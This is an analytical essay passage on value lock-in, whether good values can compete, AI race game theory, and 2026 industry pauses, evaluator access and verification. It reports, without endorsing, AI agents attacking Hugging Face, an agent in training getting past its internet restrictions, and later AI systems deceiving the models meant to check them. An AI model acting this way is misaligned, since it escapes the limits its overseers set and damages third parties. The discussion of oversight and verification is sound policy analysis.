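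The case for permanence therefore depends on engineering. Its best-supported part is information storage, since computers already copy data almost perfectly and correct errors. Nobody has built an AI that reliably enforces a constitution, and the claims about designed citizens and star systems are conjectures about technology that doesn't exist. In *Weak point in "most important century"*, on Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky lists lock-in among the weakest points of his argument that this may be the most important century in history. He calls his main discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy", though he links to informal notes by Riedel, who later co-wrote *AGI and lock-in*.

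### Drift in the ruling system and mistakes at the start

Stored values don't change, but the AI systems that apply them have to keep learning. If each generation of systems copied its goals from the previous one with a 99.9% chance of getting them right, the goals would have only a 37% chance of surviving a thousand generations intact. Checking each generation against the original stops small errors from building up.

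The original AI system may be a poor judge, though, because it has to rule on situations that didn't exist when it was trained. It would need to learn about them first, and what it learned might change its views. The newer systems may also become so much more capable than the original that they can deceive it. A hegemon could avoid this danger by refusing to use AI systems that the original can't check, but a state that has to compete might need to use them.

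A perfect copy also preserves every mistake in the first version. An AI that faithfully enforced the Supreme Court's 1896 reading of the Constitution would have kept American schools segregated. Some mistakes would make a regime less stable. For example, a permanent ban on all virus research might leave a society without a vaccine when it needed one.

These problems may be smaller for a tyrant, because "keep this man in power" is easier to specify than justice or a good life. But even that goal has hard cases. For example, the man might copy his mind, and the copies might disagree about who should rule.

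People who want a good society could try to preserve a way of changing the rules instead of a fixed set of rules. MacAskill allows for this, since the values he has in mind can include a procedure for revising them. But each revision gives opponents a chance to take over. Suppose a society reviews its rules once a century, and each review has a one in a thousand chance of letting in a change that ends the reviews for good. Over a million years, the society would have to get through 10,000 reviews, and its chance of doing so is about 0.005%. To have an even chance of lasting that long, it would need to keep the risk to about seven in 100,000 per review.

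### Whether tyranny would outlast a good order

If a good order has to tolerate dissent and let new minds form their own views, it may be less durable than a tyranny that does neither. Suppose good orders last 1,000 years on average, tyrannies last 100,000, and each always gives way to the other. In the long run, the world then spends about 1% of its time under a good order, even if it starts with one. Tarsney's r is the sum of the rates at which good orders and tyrannies end, or slightly more than one in a thousand a year. After 5,000 years, a world that started well is less than one percentage point more likely to have a good order than a world that started badly. If tyrannies never ended, good orders would eventually disappear.

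There are also reasons to expect good orders to last longer. In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, a country with a strong state and a strong society returns to that balance after a shock, unless the shock is large enough to push it towards despotism or a weak state. Free debate helps people find mistakes before they become disasters. MacAskill suggests that the American founders may already have secured a very long future for some of their values. Their constitution has survived in a modified but recognizable form, and its influence could continue if the United States leads the transition and builds liberal principles into AI-enforced institutions.

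AI would weaken some of these advantages. Many tyrannies fell because the ruler died or soldiers refused to shoot, and AI could remove both weaknesses. A dictator with good AI advisers could also learn about his mistakes without allowing a free press. So the short lives of past dictatorships are little evidence about how long future ones would last. A dictator could decide to give up power, as MacAskill notes, but over a long reign he would have many chances to make that harder for himself and his heirs.

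Nobody has measured how long an AI-enforced order of either kind would last, so the difference in durability is a conjecture. It also depends on how much openness a good order needs. A society could leave almost everything open to debate and use loyal AI systems only to stop anyone from seizing power. Such a society would be better protected than any past democracy, but it would depend on the same kind of machines as a tyranny, and whoever gained control of them could permanently end the debate.

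## Whether competition favours bad values

A good society could survive coups and plagues and still lose control of the future to rivals that grow faster. Joe Carlsmith, then a senior research analyst at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, examines this worry in his July 2025 talk *Can goodness compete?* By goodness he means things such as consciousness, pleasure, beauty, leisure and concern for the weak. Competition rewards power, which is distinct from all of these. In the nightmare scenario he describes, competitors eliminate consciousness because it reduces their output.

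Carlsmith thinks the worry mixes up four questions. The first is whether human workers can compete with machines, and the second is whether making AI pursue good aims takes extra resources. The third is whether rivalry might destroy things that every side would rather keep. The fourth is whether good values might be a disadvantage in themselves, even if alignment took no extra resources and nobody wasted anything. He considers the fourth the hardest, because rivals can agree to stop the waste, but an agreement wouldn't remove a real conflict over what they want.

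### Workers, values and the cost of alignment

Carlsmith expects human workers to lose out to machines, which will do almost every job better and more cheaply once technology is advanced enough. Demand for human priests and poets, which some people offer as a counterexample, would last only if the people who want them still had money. Keeping human work important in the long run would take massive limits on competition, which he doesn't favour.

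Human values could still compete even if AIs did the work. When parents hire a guard to protect their children, the guard's work serves the parents' values, and an AI could replace the guard without changing the parents' aims. In a common picture of the future, AI systems earn money and fight wars for their owners, who spend the proceeds as they like. Carlsmith finds this picture strange and isn't sure that values separate so neatly from the work that serves them, but he accepts it for the sake of argument to see what problem would remain.

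Good aims may be harder to give to an AI than bad ones. Clicks are easy to count, for example, so training an AI to get clicks is easier than training it to improve people's lives. Researchers call the resulting disadvantage an alignment tax. Schaeffer's notes on a shorter version of the talk list two kinds. Developers who align their AI may work more slowly or spend more, and the values themselves may rule out profitable actions. Better engineering could remove only the first kind. Carlsmith thinks the second kind best explains why gradual disempowerment is still frightening even if AI systems are perfectly aligned.

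### Waste that an agreement could prevent

Carlsmith's main example of waste comes from Robin Hanson's *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998). Several groups race to settle the universe, and each burns many of the resources it finds to reach the next place first. They would all prefer to go slower, but each is afraid of falling behind.

A small example with invented numbers shows why. Two groups, A and B, want to fill as many galaxies as possible with happy people, and 100 galaxies are available. A group that races burns 30% of every galaxy it claims as fuel. If only one group races, it claims 80 galaxies. If both race or neither does, each claims 50. The table shows the resources each group has left, measured in galaxies.

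| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | A 50, B 50 | A 20, B 56 |
| A races | A 56, B 20 | A 35, B 35 |

Each group does better by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and get 35 each instead of the 50 each they would get if both held back. Arms races work the same way. Both groups therefore want an agreement to hold back, and this would be equally true if group A wanted happy people and group B wanted paperclips. Carlsmith is optimistic about such problems because nobody wants the waste and better technology may make promises easier to keep.

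Aligned AI systems don't solve this problem on their own. *Thomas Larsen's Shortform* points out that AI systems competing on behalf of different owners would normally give those owners whatever surplus they produce. But war and competition might use up the whole surplus.

Agreements also need enforcement. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Guive Assadi of GovAI considers whether competition or choice will shape the long run, and collects hopeful and discouraging examples. In one hopeful case, fishers in Alanya, Turkey, prevented overfishing in the 1970s without any outside authority. They limited the number of licences, drew lots for fishing spots, moved along one spot each day, and policed the system themselves.

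Robots that enforce treaties might do the same for rival states, but each side would have to trust the software. Entrants in a 2015 programming contest had to write innocent-looking code that would rig inspections of dismantled nuclear weapons. The winning program could make an object with very little nuclear material pass as a weapon. A state could have used it to get credit for destroying weapons it had secretly kept.

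### Whether good agents can copy any strategy

Even with perfect enforcement, agents with good values might lose to competitors. The strategy-stealing assumption is that they have no built-in disadvantage, because they can copy any strategy a competitor uses. The name comes from a proof about certain games in which an extra move never hurts. If the second player had a winning strategy, the first player could make any opening move and then copy that strategy. Both players would then win, which is impossible, so the second player has no winning strategy.

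Christiano (2019), in *The strategy-stealing assumption*, imagines that people control 99% of the world's resources and an unaligned AI controls 1%. Using an argument from Jessica Taylor, he supposes that people split into 99 groups, each as good at gaining influence as the AI. All 100 competitors are then in the same position and can expect equal shares, so people keep 99% of the total on average. Carlsmith illustrates the idea with a utilitarian who competes with an AI that wants paperclips. Both gather resources and defend themselves in the same way, and they differ only in what they finally make.

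Carlsmith lists several reasons why agents with good values might lose to agents with bad ones. Good agents may refuse to lie or steal. The winning strategy might involve suffering, exploitation or tyranny, which only a good agent would count as a loss. People often reply that free societies have done very well, but he thinks a century of evidence covers only a few of the possible political systems. Good agents may also have to protect fragile human bodies, or spend resources on making sure their successors share their values. Bad values may be easier to spread by persuasion. And agents that don't stop to think may get ahead of careful ones, even if they would regret their actions on reflection.

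Copying a rival's strategy also requires understanding it. If an AI adviser acts only on plans that its user can understand, the user can't benefit from a strategy too complicated to explain, but a rival AI without a human supervisor could still use it.

The hardest case involves agents with power-maximizing values, which means they value growth and resources for their own sake. Carlsmith calls them "locusts" in the talk, though he later regretted the word because it makes them sound like pests. An AI that wants paperclips has a reason not to burn a galaxy for a little extra speed, because it could turn the galaxy into paperclips instead, but a power maximizer has no other use for the galaxy.

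In the example with 100 galaxies, suppose that B is a power maximizer and counts each galaxy it claims in full, even if it burns part of it. B gets 50 if both groups race and 50 if both hold back, so it gains nothing from a treaty to hold back. If it also enjoys burning things, the treaty makes it worse off. B would likewise be happy to keep building weapons in an arms race. Carlsmith says that holding back from a destructive contest makes sense when the other side might do the same, which a leopard, for example, would not.

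A could still try giving B ten of its galaxies to stop racing. A would then keep 40 whole galaxies, which is better than 35, and B would have 60. But B would use the extra galaxies to grow, and could then demand more. The deal would work only if someone could hold B to it permanently.

Carlsmith admits that choosing the worst possible rival is "a little cheat-sy". Good values might have no disadvantage against the rivals that actually appear. But power maximizers could emerge without anyone designing them. If agents that value money and influence for their own sake do slightly better than agents that treat them as a means, competition will gradually favour the first kind. He also doubts that all competitors can be ranked from weakest to strongest. A shark beats a gorilla in the water but not on land, so which values do best may depend on the environment.

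### How much a small advantage matters

A small difference in growth rates can eventually overcome an enormous difference in size. If a group starts with one millionth of its rival's resources and grows one percentage point a year faster, it catches up after

ln(1,000,000)/0.01 ≈ 1,380 years

Starting with a billionth would delay this by only about 690 years. If the growth advantage were instead a tenth as large, it would take about 13,800 years in total.

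But the group has to catch up before growth ends. If all resources have owners after 500 years, the group will have only about 1/6,700 as much as its rival, and it will stay that small if defence is easy.

The same calculation shows how small costs add up for groups with good values. Suppose two groups could each grow 5% a year by reinvesting everything, but one spends 1% of its investment budget on checking that its successors share its values. That group grows 4.95% a year and falls behind by a factor of ten in about 4,600 years.

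During space settlement, travel speed limits growth. Carlsmith imagines a power maximizer that burns whole galaxies to travel 1% faster. Ignoring the expansion of the universe, a rival that expands at 90% of the speed of light and leaves 1,000 years earlier would arrive first only within about 91,000 light-years, roughly the width of the Milky Way. But if the rival already travels at 99.9% of the speed of light, nobody can go much faster, and the same head start keeps it ahead for about a million light-years.

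### Older arguments about evolution

Hanson argues that selection would shape the settlers. The first groups to reach new territory launch the next wave of settlers from there. After many waves, the frontier belongs to the descendants of those who put the most into expansion, whatever their ancestors wanted. In Assadi's summary, agents that use resources for anything except copying themselves gradually lose out to agents that don't.

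In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), Bostrom argues that evolution may not lead to better forms of life, and could keep producing intelligent, complex organizations while removing everything people care about. Digital minds, for example, might hand over more and more of their thinking to specialized programs that do it better, until no conscious mind was left. People may have evolved art and humour partly to show off their abilities, and these habits could disappear too if there were easier ways to test ability. Bostrom suggests that the only remedy might be a worldwide policy that changes which traits evolution favours.

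Assadi defines an evolutionary future as one in which competition takes the world in a direction, good or bad, that almost nobody would have chosen. His main historical example is farming. Early farmers were sicker and worse fed than hunter-gatherers, but their land could feed more people, so they usually won fights over territory. Over thousands of years, hunter-gatherers moved away, died or took up farming. The writer Jared Diamond called farming the worst mistake in human history, but Assadi replies that it wasn't a mistake, because nobody chose it.

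Choice seems to matter more today. Many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, even though nuclear power is generally safer and the restrictions probably hurt their economies. Assadi gives two reasons why this might not last. First, if a fixed stock of resources can produce only so much wealth, income per person must eventually stop rising, and population growth could then push people back to bare survival. Second, rapid technological change keeps altering which practices succeed, so no practice has time to displace the rest. If technology stops changing, the most competitive practices could do so.

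He identifies three conditions that could each prevent an evolutionary future. A world government could ban practices that bring a competitive advantage but that nobody wants. Separate powers could achieve the same thing by coordinating closely. Or defence could be so much easier than attack that communities could ignore their competitors. Someone who thinks an evolutionary future is inevitable without any of these conditions should accept that

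P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defence, given neither)

If each probability on the right is one half, the chance of an evolutionary future is at least 12.5%. To get the lower limit below 1%, each condition would need about a 79% chance of holding when the earlier ones fail. These figures assume that people avoid extinction and an AI takeover first. If there is a 20% chance that they don't, the 12.5% falls to 10%.

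The true figure could be higher, because the conditions only make choice possible. A world government might choose not to limit competition, or might not last. But the lower limit does not hold if competition can lead to a future that people would have chosen anyway. Assadi leaves open how good an evolutionary future would be.

### Whether defence would protect good values

Geography may have protected some people from competition. Assadi suggests that hunter-gatherers on the Andaman Islands in the Indian Ocean could keep their way of life because farmers couldn't reach them by ship. Distance might also protect groups in space. In tens of billions of years, the expansion of the universe will have carried groups of galaxies too far apart to affect each other.

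If defence eventually becomes easy, a group with good values could compete as hard as anyone until it is safe, then spend its resources on what it cares about. Carl Shulman made an early version of this argument. The strategy would require people to give up much of what they want now for the sake of a distant future.

The distance between stars favours defence, because attacks would be slow and use a lot of resources, while a small part of a star's resources might be enough to protect it. But the most efficient structures in space may be too large to dodge an attack, and protecting them could take a lot of resources. Carlsmith is surprised by how often people tell him they are confident that defence will win.

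In a comment on the talk, Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, puts the chance that defence has the advantage in most respects at about 80%. He concludes that doing nothing about power maximizers would lose perhaps 20% of the future's expected value. He is treating nearly all the value as lost if attack has the advantage, and almost none if defence does.

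But strong defence would protect power maximizers too. If they claimed half of all galaxies while others were still deciding what to do, nobody could take them back. The expected loss would then be 20% plus half of the remaining 80%, or 60%. Greenblatt himself raises a similar concern that a race to launch space probes could leave behind people who want more time to think, and could make it harder to put safeguards in place everywhere.

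He also worries about vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of empty space into a more stable state that would spread outwards and destroy everything it reached. If someone could trigger it, an agent with few resources could ruin the future unless others policed against it everywhere. Greenblatt puts the chance that this is physically possible for some civilization at around 40%. Strong defences around each star system wouldn't help, so some control would still be needed even if defence is otherwise easy.

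### What competition might preserve

The AI researcher Beren Millidge thinks competition may do less damage to human values than people fear. In a December 2025 talk, published as *Transcript of Beren Millidge's Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop*, he asks how human values might survive under "AI polytheism", in which many AI systems compete. He contrasts this with "AI monotheism", in which one AI improves itself until it far exceeds all others.

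*When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values* (2026), the version on Millidge's own website, argues that human values evolved under Malthusian competition, in which populations grow until they have barely enough to live on. If such competition can produce creatures like us, he reasons, a model in which it removes everything we value must be wrong somewhere. Millidge gives competition itself much more credit for art and kindness than the usual explanation does, which attributes them to slack, meaning spare resources that let people depart from the most competitive strategy.

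The argument shows that harsh competition can produce values people recognize, but it is weak evidence of how often this happens. People judge evolution's results with values that evolution gave them, so human evolution was bound to look favourable to them. Human ancestors also had reason to cooperate, because they had roughly equal power and needed each other's help. AI systems might cooperate with each other for the same reason and still have no use for people. Carlsmith similarly argues that competition may reward being kind to useful partners but gives much less reason to be kind to the weak.

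One commenter on the LessWrong copy of the talk *When does competition lead to recognisable values* argues that a sufficiently capable AI could cooperate, explore or act angry strategically, without valuing friendship or curiosity for their own sake. The commenter thinks learning when to do each should be no harder for such an AI than working out quantum mechanics. The commenter wants real friendship to survive, and doesn't consider an AI that only calculates the benefits of cooperation to be a friend.

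Consciousness may have better prospects. Power maximizers would need to build spaceships and outthink their rivals, so they would probably be highly intelligent. Carlsmith thinks it is an open question whether any mind that can model itself and reflect on its own thoughts is conscious. If every such mind is, a world full of power maximizers would be full of conscious minds, and Bostrom's unconscious economy would be much less likely. But conscious minds can suffer, so that alone wouldn't make the world good.

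Carlsmith is less hopeful about the other things he values. Pleasure might exist wherever agents get what they want, though he finds this harder to believe. He is not convinced that beauty comes from efficient design, as some people say it does in a gazelle, because he doesn't find missiles very beautiful. He does think a competitive world might stay varied, with strategies that keep changing as they do in an ecosystem, instead of filling up with copies of one thing. He suggests that some people might admire such a world and others find it horrifying, as they do nature today.

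A member of Carlsmith's audience thought markets offered more hope, because companies compete to give people what they want. Carlsmith answered that markets respond to wants only when someone can pay. A market between two unconscious AI systems, one that wants staples and one that wants paperclips, could run well and produce nothing that matters.

### Limiting competition without ending it

Carlsmith concludes that the best futures would require a good deal of restraint on competition, at least against power-maximizing values. He thinks unlimited competition could plausibly turn out very badly, so people shouldn't just allow it and hope for the best. A society might ban the creation of power maximizers, or limit space settlement, reproduction, military power or technological progress. These measures frighten him too, and he compares them to the myth of Cronus, who ate his children because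 of a prophecy that they would overthrow him.

Stopping competition may not be possible. The people in control would need to foresee new threats and keep their own group from splitting or changing its values for the worse, while still leaving it room to learn. Competition also takes place at many levels, and it isn't clear which kinds they would have to stop. Assadi adds that anyone who believes competition shapes history more than decisions do should doubt that a decision to stop it would work.

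Even if control is possible, it might do more harm than good. Carlsmith warns against comparing unlimited competition with one's favourite version of control, because control might lead to tyranny, incompetence or stagnation. Suppose the future would be worth 90 out of 100 under well-run limits, 10 under badly run ones and 40 under unlimited competition. Trying to impose limits is then worthwhile if the chance of running them well is above 37.5%. Greenblatt estimates that the expected loss is only about 20%, which would make unlimited competition worth 80 and raise the required chance to above 87.5%.

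World government carries the greatest danger of this kind. Assadi quotes the economist Bryan Caplan, who fears that a worldwide totalitarian state would have no better-run neighbours to embarrass or overtake it. It could avoid all change, which is easier than working out which changes threaten its power. Hanson worries that a world government without competitors might decay with age, as companies, legal systems and software tend to do.

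Another member of Carlsmith's audience suggested a much narrower rule that would ban only power maximization. Carlsmith agreed that this would help if other bad values had little or no advantage. The rule would still be hard to apply, because power maximization comes in degrees. A company that seeks profit for its shareholders may behave almost exactly like one that seeks growth for its own sake.

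Any limit could also leave a civilization weaker than aliens who never limited themselves. Carlsmith accepts that the civilization would probably lose to them or have to join an arms race. He suspects that life is so rare that no aliens are close enough to matter, but he isn't certain.

Carlsmith agreed that his conclusion isn't very different from what liberal democracies already do with capitalism. But democracies can usually try a rule, see what goes wrong and change it. Limits on space settlement would allow fewer such corrections, because nobody could catch a probe that had already left at close to the speed of light.

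## Whether developers and governments can slow down together

Any limit on competition needs rivals to accept it, because a company or country that takes care on its own may lose its place to one that doesn't. Rivals would first have to accept such limits during the transition itself. The hopeful views all depend on this to some degree. Moral trade needs contracts that the strongest party can't break. The coalition of people and AI systems needs some years in which no member pulls far ahead, and people who want to reflect before they settle space need rivals who will wait. Narayanan and Kapoor need the least cooperation, since they expect slow adoption to provide the time, but they still rely on governments to coordinate defences.

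### A game with two stable outcomes

Suppose that two AI companies, A and B, each decide whether to slow down or race. Each cell gives A's payoff, then B's.

| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| A races | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

If A thinks B will slow with probability p, slowing gives A an average of 4p. Racing gives 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. Slowing is therefore better only if p is above two thirds.

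Both outcomes are stable because neither company gains by switching alone. Companies that don't trust each other can therefore keep racing, even though both would be better off slowing down. The dividing line, like the ridge in the toy landscape, is a two-thirds chance that the other company slows. At 70%, slowing is slightly better than racing (2.8 against 2.7), and at 60% it is slightly worse (2.4 against 2.6). If a company has three rivals that decide independently, and slowing is better only when all three slow too, the threshold rises to about 87% for each rival.

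Now suppose that racing alone has a payoff of 5 instead of 3. The expected payoff from racing is then 2 + 3p, which is higher than the 4p from slowing down for any value of p. Each side does better by racing even if it trusts the other to slow down. This is the prisoner's dilemma, which the two groups racing to claim galaxies also faced.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) called the AI industry a prisoner's dilemma in July because no company could risk slowing down alone. But a company that slows alone gets nothing in either version of the game. The versions differ in what a company would do if it were sure that its rivals would slow. That depends partly on how dangerous the company thinks its own AI is. A company that expects enormous profits from a lead might value racing alone at 5, but a bad enough accident might persuade it that 3 is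 more accurate.

### Promises that depend on rivals

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, defined levels of AI capability and the safeguards each level required. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

Anthropic dropped that promise in February 2026. Version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) relies on a safety roadmap and risk reports, and has an appendix of commitments related to competitors. The company explained that if one developer paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (quoted in Shapero, *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*, 2026). According to Semafor, an executive also saw no sense in unilateral commitments while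 competitors were "blazing ahead".

This is the right answer in the game if rivals will probably race, because racing then yields 2 and slowing yields 0. But it also shows that a promise binds a company only weakly when the company can rewrite it. Anthropic dropped the pledge after about 29 months without needing anyone's permission.

A company that promises to slow down only if its rivals do too avoids the worst outcome, slowing down alone, provided that each company can see what the others are doing. Fudan University describes one such proposal, in which well-funded laboratories in several countries would stop under the same conditions, subject to verification. But if one laboratory refuses, all the others are released from their promises. Tech Trenches' sceptical blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* dismisses a conditional promise Anthropic made in June as "a pledge that never has to be kept".

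In July, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They describe intense pressure on every company and country not to slow down alone, and ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down together. The statement does not bind anyone, including the signatories' employers. But John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed because he thought it would help establish common knowledge that coordination might be necessary. If the staff of two companies all privately want to slow down, but each group believes the other wants to race, both companies will race.

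### Companies that stopped on their own

After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI twice stopped some of its work. In August it paused one kind of training for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold until the 28th, according to its own *Path to Astra*. On 20 September an agent in training got past its internet restrictions. OpenAI then said it would pause all other training, testing and tool use by its most capable models, the Press Trust of India reported. It also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its limits in internal tests, according to Reuters.

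OpenAI imposed all of this on itself. No rival promised anything in return, outsiders relied largely on OpenAI's own account, and the company decided when to start again. The blogger thezvi noted in *AI #196* that OpenAI had released newer models, Astra 6.2 and Sol 6.2, by late November. Former OpenAI employee Steven Adler told Fortune (2026) in September that the industry's temporary slowdowns were a good first step, but that it needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions.

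An accident also gives a company a reason to stop even if every rival keeps going, because it risks lawsuits and lost customers if its agents might break into another firm. OpenAI's halts show that a leading company can stop for some weeks, but they are much weaker evidence about whether it would keep an agreement when stopping was expensive and nothing had gone wrong.

Anthropic's delay in November is a better test in this respect. The company moved its next model's pretraining from November to January; pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. In a passage reproduced in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), chief executive Dario Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic wanted better security and alignment first. Dozens of engineers moved from improving capabilities to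 work such as safety and monitoring, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), and Anthropic was moving more than 100 other employees.

Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see the new one. The delay also barely interrupted sales, since Anthropic released two new models on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading. But Anthropic had mentioned the delay in its October filing for investors, where a false statement carries legal risk, so even Tech Trenches believes that the company delayed something.

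Rivals didn't wait. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). In the game, Anthropic should have gained nothing from its choice. It probably made that choice anyway because real companies can slow down by degrees. Amodei says that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so six weeks might use up half of a three-month lead. That loss is significant but bearable, and better protection against theft of the model benefits Anthropic whatever others do. Smaller experiments also continued. A two-year delay would be harder to bear, and no company has tried one.

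### Letting outsiders check

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) had set out a wider plan in September. It proposes that AI companies give independent evaluators the same access as employees, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to giving evaluators this access, which Amodei considers the key to verifying any later promise about pace.

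Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made the same promise that day, and Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote that Amodei was right, according to Financial Express' *‘We must slow the pace’*. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, counted all four of the biggest AI companies as endorsing a slower pace within nine hours. But three days later, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down, and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety concerns, ETV Bharat reported.

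Anthropic has begun to keep its promise. On 15 October, it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR had started work. Six METR employees received company hardware, office space and access to internal tools. They may publish their findings without prior approval, subject to limited redactions, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*.

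This goes well beyond the usual practice of letting outsiders test a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo hopes to become an embedded evaluator, so it has an interest in arguing that they are necessary, but the timing of the attack supports its argument.

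The access has limits. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab" and notes that large banks get whole teams of resident examiners. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi adds that AI companies do not let evaluators see everything an employee can, partly because they have intellectual property to protect. For example, METR's October report on Anthropic's research was heavily redacted.

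Evaluators can verify a slowdown only if the company has promised one. Anthropic now has a small rule of this kind. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model to make future models more capable. Safety research is exempt, and Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic decides what counts as safety research. For example, an experiment that makes a model better at following complicated instructions could reasonably count as safety research or as capabilities research.

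### What governments did

President Trump said in late September that the country was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to the Associated Press. On 29 September he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Each company agreed to monitor its models, appoint an internal team to check the monitoring, hire an outside auditor and put a board committee in charge of these measures.

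Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force (Hindustan Times, *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*). It also names no common auditor or testing method (Business Standard, *US AI accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord's four layers of checks don't limit how fast anyone may develop AI, which helps explain why Zuckerberg could sign and praise it.

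The same government had already restricted AI models. Fortune (2026) reported in July that Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that officials forced OpenAI to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. The restrictions covered only the use of finished models, so the companies could still train new ones. But these cases show that a state can restrain the AI companies on its territory when it wants to.

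Amodei wants Congress to go further. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, outlines a law that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, and would limit how fast AI can build its own successors. He suggests that every company wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help develop the next. Anthropic now waits 14 days. He still calls a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might get ahead. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, complains that the plan doesn't specify who would restrain the regulator. In the prisoner's dilemma version of the game, however, companies would need some rule of this kind because goodwill alone can't keep them from racing.

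American law wouldn't bind China, but China may gain less from racing alone than people assume. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese companies are six to seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow them closely. They learn from American models, borrow proven methods, and sometimes steal secrets, so they would have less to copy if American companies slowed down. The article still predicts that limits on American computing power would shrink the American lead. If its estimates are roughly right, the United States could start with rules at home, as AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests, and use the time to seek an agreement.

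The American and Chinese governments have begun to talk about AI. After a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping in September, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a regular dialogue on the technology, according to Axios, with the next exchange due by November. The channel could stop one side from mistaking an accident for an attack, but it doesn't limit what either side may build.

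### What the record supports

| Step | Whom it bound | What outsiders could check | Who could enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 2023 pledge to pause | Anthropic | Its published policy and reports | Nobody |
| OpenAI's pauses and shelved release | OpenAI | Mainly OpenAI's own reports | Nobody |
| The employees' letter | Nobody | Nothing to check | Nobody |
| Evaluators inside Anthropic | Anthropic | METR's findings, with redactions | Nobody, though METR can publish |
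| White House accord | Six companies | Reports that auditors choose or are allowed to publish | Nobody |
| Anthropic's delayed training | Anthropic | Company statements, including one to investors | Nobody |
| US restrictions on new models | Anthropic and OpenAI | Whether customers had access | The US government |
| US-China hotline and dialogue | Neither side's AI development | Whether the talks take place | Nobody |

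These steps in 2026 show that companies can stop some of their work for weeks, and that at least one will accept a delay without an accident forcing it to. None of them was an agreement between rivals to slow down, so they don't show whether such an agreement would hold.

The many calls for a slowdown are harder to interpret, because a company that would cheat on an agreement also wants its rivals to slow down. Racing alone is worth 5 to it, and racing together only 2, so it has reason to sign letters and praise restraint. Actions that would hurt a cheat more than an honest company are better evidence. Probably the best example so far is admitting evaluators who can publish what they find. This would be stronger evidence if each company's evaluators could check whether it was keeping a promise about pace that its rivals had also made.

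### Counting missiles and checking training runs

Countries have verified agreements of this sort before. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which banned all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. By 1991 they had destroyed 2,692 missiles while inspectors from each side watched. For 13 years each country also kept inspectors outside one of the other's missile factories to check what left it.

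The American inspectors had the harder job because the Soviet factory at Votkinsk still made a permitted long-range missile, and part of it looked much like part of a banned one. The treaty let the inspectors measure the containers leaving the factory and scan some of them, so they could tell the two missiles apart without learning everything about the permitted one.

Inspections weren't enough to make the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty last. The factory inspections ended in 2001, and the United States withdrew in 2019 after accusing Russia of deploying a banned missile, which Russia denied. An agreement also needs someone to penalize the cheating that inspectors report.

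The game shows how much inspection and punishment can do together. Take the version in which racing alone pays 5, and suppose that any company caught racing loses 2. If inspectors catch racers with probability d, slowing is the better choice when

p > 2 − 2d

If inspectors catch half of the companies that race, a company is still better off racing unless it is certain that its rival will slow down. If they catch three quarters, a company is better off slowing down once it thinks its rival is more than 50% likely to do so. If they catch nine tenths, that threshold falls to 20%. Good inspection therefore makes up for a lack of trust, as long as companies caught racing are actually penalized.

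AI is harder to inspect than missiles. When a type of missile is banned completely, finding one proves cheating, but a speed limit on AI allows most research, and the same chips can run both permitted and forbidden experiments. A finished model is a file that someone can copy in secret. Inspectors who see enough to judge a training run may also learn how to build a better model, so a company has more to lose from admitting them than a missile factory had from letting foreigners measure containers. American companies already withhold information from American evaluators and are unlikely to show more to Chinese ones.

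Some features of AI development would make an agreement to slow down easier to check. The largest training runs need data centres that use as much electricity as a city, and only a few companies can afford them. Computers can also keep detailed records of what they run, and software could search those records for forbidden work, though inspectors would need a way to confirm that nobody had altered them.

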